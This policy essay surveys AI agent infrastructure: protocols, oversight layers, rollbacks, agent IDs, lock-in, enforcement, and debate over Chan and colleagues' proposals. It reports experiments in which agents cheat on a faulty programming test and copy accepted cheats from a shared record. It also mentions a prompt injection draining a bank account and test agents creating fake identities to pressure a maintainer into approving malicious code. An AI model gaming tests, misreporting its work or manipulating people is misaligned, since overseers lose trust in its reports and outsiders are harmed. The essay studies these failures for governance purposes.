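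The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data instead. A travel agent might use MCP to search its company's booking database and A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which is directed by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, less than a year after its launch. Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their agent platforms, and more than 150 organisations back it.

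Both protocols are still changing. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, which changed its message rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that agents now report a task in progress as "TASK_STATE_WORKING" instead of "working", so older software has to be updated to process the new message. MCP's July 2026 specification removed the opening exchange that set up each session, which makes it easier to spread requests over many servers. The foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes this as a break with the earlier standard.

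These protocols improve agents' usefulness more than their safety. An agent card, like the cards proposed for bots, contains only its author's claims. Easier communication also helps spam, scams and worms spread, so Chan and colleagues want ways to block particular agents and scan messages for attacks.

### Intervening, committing, reporting and undoing

An oversight layer screens the actions an agent proposes and picks out those that need review. The reviewer, who can be the user, a manager or a trusted automated system, can reject the action or give the agent missing information. If a prompt injection tells an agent to empty its user's bank account, the layer could hold the transfer and ask the user first. The layer also records who approved what and which agents have their actions rejected most often. An insurer could use the rejection data to set prices. The main weakness is that people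 ignore warnings that come too often and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Automated review avoids human fatigue, but a good reviewer costs money to run, and a cheaper one may miss more harmful actions.

A commitment device makes a promise hard to break. Suppose ten agents would each benefit from a shared database that costs £8,000, but none wants to pay unless others do too. Each could pledge £1,000 on condition that at least seven others do the same, as backers do on Kickstarter. Agents could write such deals as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move the money automatically once the conditions are met. The parties can inspect the program beforehand. The main practical limit is that the program needs reliable information about whether the conditions have been met, such as whether a builder has finished a roof. Chan and colleagues also worry that commitment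 devices may help agents cooperate at the expense of everyone outside the deal.

An incident reporting system collects reports of events that caused or nearly caused harm, filters them and passes the useful ones to someone who can act. Chan's version is new in that agents, as well as people, would file reports. If one company's agent infects another's with a malicious prompt, the first company may never see the damage, but the second agent could report it. Such reports would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no deployer monitors them. The main weakness is that an attacker could use agents to write thousands of plausible false reports, making the real ones hard to find. Requiring reporters to prove that they are, or act for, a real person would help, though it might also deter whistleblowers. Reports also achieve little if nobody has to respond to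 them, which Chan and colleagues found was true of the public AI incident databases of 2025.

A rollback undoes an agent's action once someone has approved a request to cancel it, for example by reversing a payment, withdrawing a message or restoring a file to an earlier state. Two users could also agree in advance that their agents' deal will be void if a neutral monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But some actions can't be undone, such as a robot injuring someone or a thief copying a stolen document. Rollbacks also create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the losses from their mistakes. A user who can cancel any bad purchase has less reason to supervise the agent that makes it, and shops lose sales they had counted on. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying premiums and a share of each loss.

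### Two experiments on agents' surroundings

All these proposals depend on the systems around an agent being able to change what it does, or at least what its actions lead to. Two experiments from November 2026 are relevant to whether such systems can change what an agent does, though neither tests Chan's proposals directly.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. If the right answer was 12, the test might require 13. Vaid told agents not to use any tricks to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone still cheated.

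Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code, in which an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests also led many to cheat. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

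Corrections helped only partly. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. This is a problem for rollbacks, because reversing a decision doesn't remove the example it set. It also suggests a log meant for investigators could do harm if other agents can read it.

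The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents that each saw the code of six neighbours, 30% were cheating by the last round when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

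That last result is a reason not to generalise too far. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the agent's own training still mattered.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All ran on Claude models. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

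With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. These gaps show that the same model can make a different choice in a team. A low score isn't necessarily a sign of misconduct, since the agents had to give up one goal or the other.

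Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, so they were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, although the explanation worked less well for the recommender.

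Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who could change any part of the software. It brought the teams close to the single agents' scores on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind on the recommender. This partly supports giving one identifiable party both the duty and the power to intervene, as an oversight layer would. But the safety lead was a copy of the same model inside the team, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outside reviewer would do.

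## Who would build and enforce it, and how others have responded

Agent IDs and communication protocols are of little use until many parties adopt them, unlike oversight layers and rollbacks. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues expect network effects to be crucial for such systems, meaning that each new user makes a system more valuable to the others.

### Adoption and lock-in

Network effects favor companies that already have large networks. Google introduced A2A with large businesses as partners, while a small developer with a better protocol might struggle to find anyone whose agents could use it. Large companies can also profit from keeping systems incompatible. A restaurant can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google, and an agent developer could likewise stop customers from taking their agents' reputations to a rival. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged competing messaging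 services to work together, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

A bad system can also become hard to leave. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. BGP has no way to verify this information, so a network can announce routes it doesn't have. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan, accidentally sent out wrong routing information and brought YouTube down worldwide. A verifiable version of BGP exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

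A made-up example shows why. Suppose that switching to a safer protocol costs each network 3 and brings it a benefit of 10 multiplied by s, the share of other networks that have already switched. If every network switched, each would be better off by 7. But a single network gains only if

10 × s > 3,

so nobody has a reason to move until 30% of the others have. If websites settled on an agent ID that was easy to forge, they could get stuck in the same way, since a website that abandoned it alone would lose agent traffic.

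HTTPS, by contrast, became the norm without any central enforcer, largely because browsers and search engines pushed for it, as the 2024 paper on IDs points out. Browsers warn visitors about sites that lack HTTPS, which gives each site a reason to adopt it whatever other sites do. Personal assistants could do the same for agent IDs by warning their users about agents without one, or by refusing to deal with those agents. Without that kind of pressure, agent IDs could easily spread as slowly as the safer version of BGP.

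### Who could require agents to comply

Service providers have the most direct control because an agent needs them to get anything done. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could offer agents an interface that requires an ID. Somebody else could write an interface that doesn't require one, so the service might also have to limit visitors without IDs. It could, for example, cap their requests at a rate that suits a person but slows down an agent.

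Governments could then require the most important services to obtain IDs from AI systems. For example, a bank might have to obtain an ID before letting an AI system make a large payment.

Compute providers, which rent out the hardware that agents run on, could help oversee some agents that have no deployer. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that they could detect very large deployments from the resources used and ask the customer to prove that its agents have identifiers or logs. This would not detect a scammer who needs only a few agents.

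Many websites don't seem ready to enforce rules on AI agents. According to eCommerceNews, a study by D3 Research found that most sites let agents in without having decided to, and kept no record of what the agents collected. Other sites had such broad blocking rules that they shut out customers' agents along with the crawlers that gather training data. A site that can't tell the two apart is far from being able to check agent IDs. This evidence is weak, since it comes from a trade-press account of one company's study.

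### Agents that people run themselves

An agent that someone runs at home, or assembles from several companies' systems, has no single deployer to give it an ID or keep its logs. Chan and colleagues note that criminals could choose such a set-up to avoid detection. The law has gaps here too, since the AI Act excludes people who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, 2026).

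That leaves the services the agent contacts, but they can't demand an ID from an agent they mistake for a person. An agent can ignore the interface meant for agents and use the ordinary web pages instead. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents in a British government test created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

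Better tests for telling people from software would help for a while, but they would have to improve as agents do. Requiring proof of human identity for risky actions, as banks do, is more durable, although agents might forge or steal the documents. It also burdens people, who would have to identify themselves because some users might be agents. In his GovAI post on the role of governments, Chan suggests that review sites such as Yelp might require proof of a real-world ID for every review, not just those that look AI-generated. Chan and colleagues would like people to be able to prove that they are human without revealing who they are, but in 2024 they left open how to do this.

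### The objection that the rules favour large companies

If useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, people who run their own agents will have to switch to one of those deployers or go without the services. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals. The approved deployers might log far more than they need to, perhaps because a government demands it, or serve speakers of less common languages badly. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

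The market for agents is already concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that almost all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A rule that favoured established deployers would add to that dependence.

In reply, the authors propose starting with voluntary standards to learn where the measures are useful before anyone makes them compulsory. They accept that criminals would not volunteer. They would also limit requirements to high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and to businesses above a certain size. Services could also accept agents without identifiers, but the missing identifier would count in deciding whether the user is liable for harm.

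Their most practical suggestion is modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically issues free HTTPS certificates to websites. A similar service could issue IDs to agents that people run themselves, so they wouldn't have to go through a large deployer to get one. The service would need funding and technical support.

This would greatly help honest users who might otherwise lose access, but it would make IDs less effective against dishonest ones. An HTTPS certificate shows who controls a web address, and a fraudulent site can get one as easily as an honest site can. A scammer could likewise get a new free ID for every call. A bank that wanted to know who was responsible for an agent would also have to ask for identity binding, which brings back much of the cost and intrusion that the free certificates were meant to avoid. Limiting the stricter requirement to risky services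 makes this trade-off easier to accept but doesn't remove it.

Public services face the same difficulty. One of Chan's later publications is about the "agentic flooding" of government services, in which agents make applying so easy that demand surges. GovAI warns in its summary that measures against these surges could make access less equitable. For example, requiring ID for benefit claims might deter floods of automated applications but also exclude people who struggle to prove who they are.

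Private scoring systems could create another kind of dependence. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, criticises a service from the credit-data company Experian that links an agent to a verified person and scores its behaviour. The firm warns that a business becomes dependent on an outside company if its agents can't operate without that company's score. It prefers Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing automated web requests, because it confirms only who sent a request and doesn't score reputation. Large companies are still involved in the scheme, since Meunier and Major, who wrote the current IETF draft, work at Cloudflare and Google.

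### What companies will build without help

Researchers and governments have less reason to fund agent infrastructure if companies will build it anyway. Chan addresses this in his GovAI post, written after Google released its agent protocol. He expects private firms to build most of it, for reasons that vary by type of infrastructure.

Firms have strong incentives to help users control their agents, because people are more likely to use an agent if they can set a spending limit, preview what it will do or undo a mistake. Firms also have strong incentives to help agents interact with websites and each other. Website owners want to keep out spam without turning away agents that are trying to buy something, and agents from different companies need a common way to communicate.

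Their incentives to manage systemic risk are weaker. Suppose several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker could hijack all their agents at once by putting one prompt injection on a supplier's website. Pooling anonymised data from many companies might reveal such a failure early. In an emergency, a "circuit breaker" could temporarily restrict agents, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. But few customers will choose an agent because it makes the whole economy safer, and competitors may be reluctant to share information.

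Chan also doubts that private incentives will always serve users well. A company might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for some purchases. It might give favoured agents faster access, or make its system incompatible with others to keep its customers. He is more optimistic about security, because private companies championed HTTPS and large technology firms have reputations to protect.

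Despite these gaps, he thinks only one task clearly needs the state, giving agents access to systems that verify government IDs. A business might want its agent to show a supplier an official ID. A contractor could build the protocol, but only the government can provide the means of checking that the ID is genuine. For the rest, he recommends that governments monitor what happens. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents, for example, and statistical agencies could track where businesses use them. If private infrastructure failed, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them or set up new institutions. He cautions that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure themselves, and that people may avoid what they build for fear of surveillance.

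This advice is hard to reconcile with the danger of lock-in. By the time a government has evidence that a protocol is insecure or unfair, most agents may depend on it. In Chan's own examples from finance, governments acted late. The United States created its council for monitoring financial stability only after the 2008 crisis, and its securities regulator standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Chan does say light measures, such as convening companies, could be worthwhile even if private provision is likely to be good enough. The history of BGP is a reason to take such measures before there is evidence of failure.

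### What developers had adopted by the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index offers a partial test of Chan's predictions. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the entries.

| What the public information showed | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP, which connects agents to tools | 20 |
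| Has a documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Supports A2A, which connects agents to each other | 6 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

This is roughly what Chan's argument predicts. Developers had widely adopted controls that customers want and a protocol that makes agents more useful, but few helped outsiders recognise their agents. Browser Use, whose agent is in the Index, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". A2A is an exception because only six agents supported it, all of them products for businesses, even though it helps agents interact.

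The comparison has limits. MCP had been available for longer than A2A or the signing scheme, and developers may do things they don't document. The figures are also almost a year old and predate the IETF working group's draft on signatures. The Index also didn't cover shared monitoring or circuit breakers, where Chan expects the largest gap.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also suggests that the gap is real. It found the most agreement on attributing agents' actions, and described infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature. Many others are working on agent governance as a whole. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, has published an agenda with 12 main questions and 45 more detailed ones. Google, Cloudflare and standards bodies are now working on identification and communication, so those areas no longer look neglected. Shared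 monitoring and ways to repair damage across companies look much more neglected.

### Citation, influence and disagreement

Chan's papers have reached a policy audience, though often through people connected to them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, listed the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues on its website, but Seth Lazar, who co-wrote it, is a scholar there, and Carnegie takes no institutional positions. The Singapore Consensus, to which Chan contributed, uses the term "agent infrastructure". The AI Agent Index draws on his work, and two of its authors, Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt, have co-written papers with him. These examples show interest in the agenda, but they are not independent judgements that it is right.

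It is harder to show that the papers changed what anyone built. MCP came out before the 2025 paper, which cites both MCP and A2A as examples. Companies also had commercial reasons to develop such protocols, regardless of Chan's work.

His involvement in European law is easier to follow. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argued that people could mistake agents' likes and shares on social media for human opinion, and that the AI Act was unclear about whether companies had to label such actions. The regulatory news service MLex reported the argument in *EU AI Act’s transparency measures might not capture AI agents, researcher says* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

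The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 resolved part of this. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the duty to disclose covers agents meant to deal with people while making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet a person should build disclosure into the agent's design. An agent that only presses "like" fits this rule less well, because it may never interact directly with anyone. The guidelines moved in the direction Chan wanted, but that doesn't show he persuaded the Commission.

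The sharpest disagreement is between companies. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, holds that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. It therefore argues that they need not obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website should avoid. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

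Perplexity has a reasonable argument, because a customer who may compare prices on a shop's website can reasonably ask why her software may not do it for her. An agent that has to identify itself is also easy to refuse, and a shop might do so for commercial reasons, such as wanting customers to see its advertisements. Amazon's position is reasonable too, since a shop can't limit a malfunctioning agent or find out who is responsible for it if the agent looks like any other visitor. Mandatory IDs alone would settle the dispute in the websites' favour. A government that wanted to protect users' choice of agent would also have to restrict the grounds on which websites could refuse one.

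A separate objection is that identifying the people behind agents, more than identifying the agents themselves, threatens anonymity. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues concede that the mere threat of losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unconventional ideas, and could make harassment easier. They reply that courts and legislatures already accept the need to identify internet users under certain conditions, and that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. An employee who uses an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud would have good reason to want an exception, but a service can't easily exempt her without also exempting someone who uses an agent to spread forged documents.
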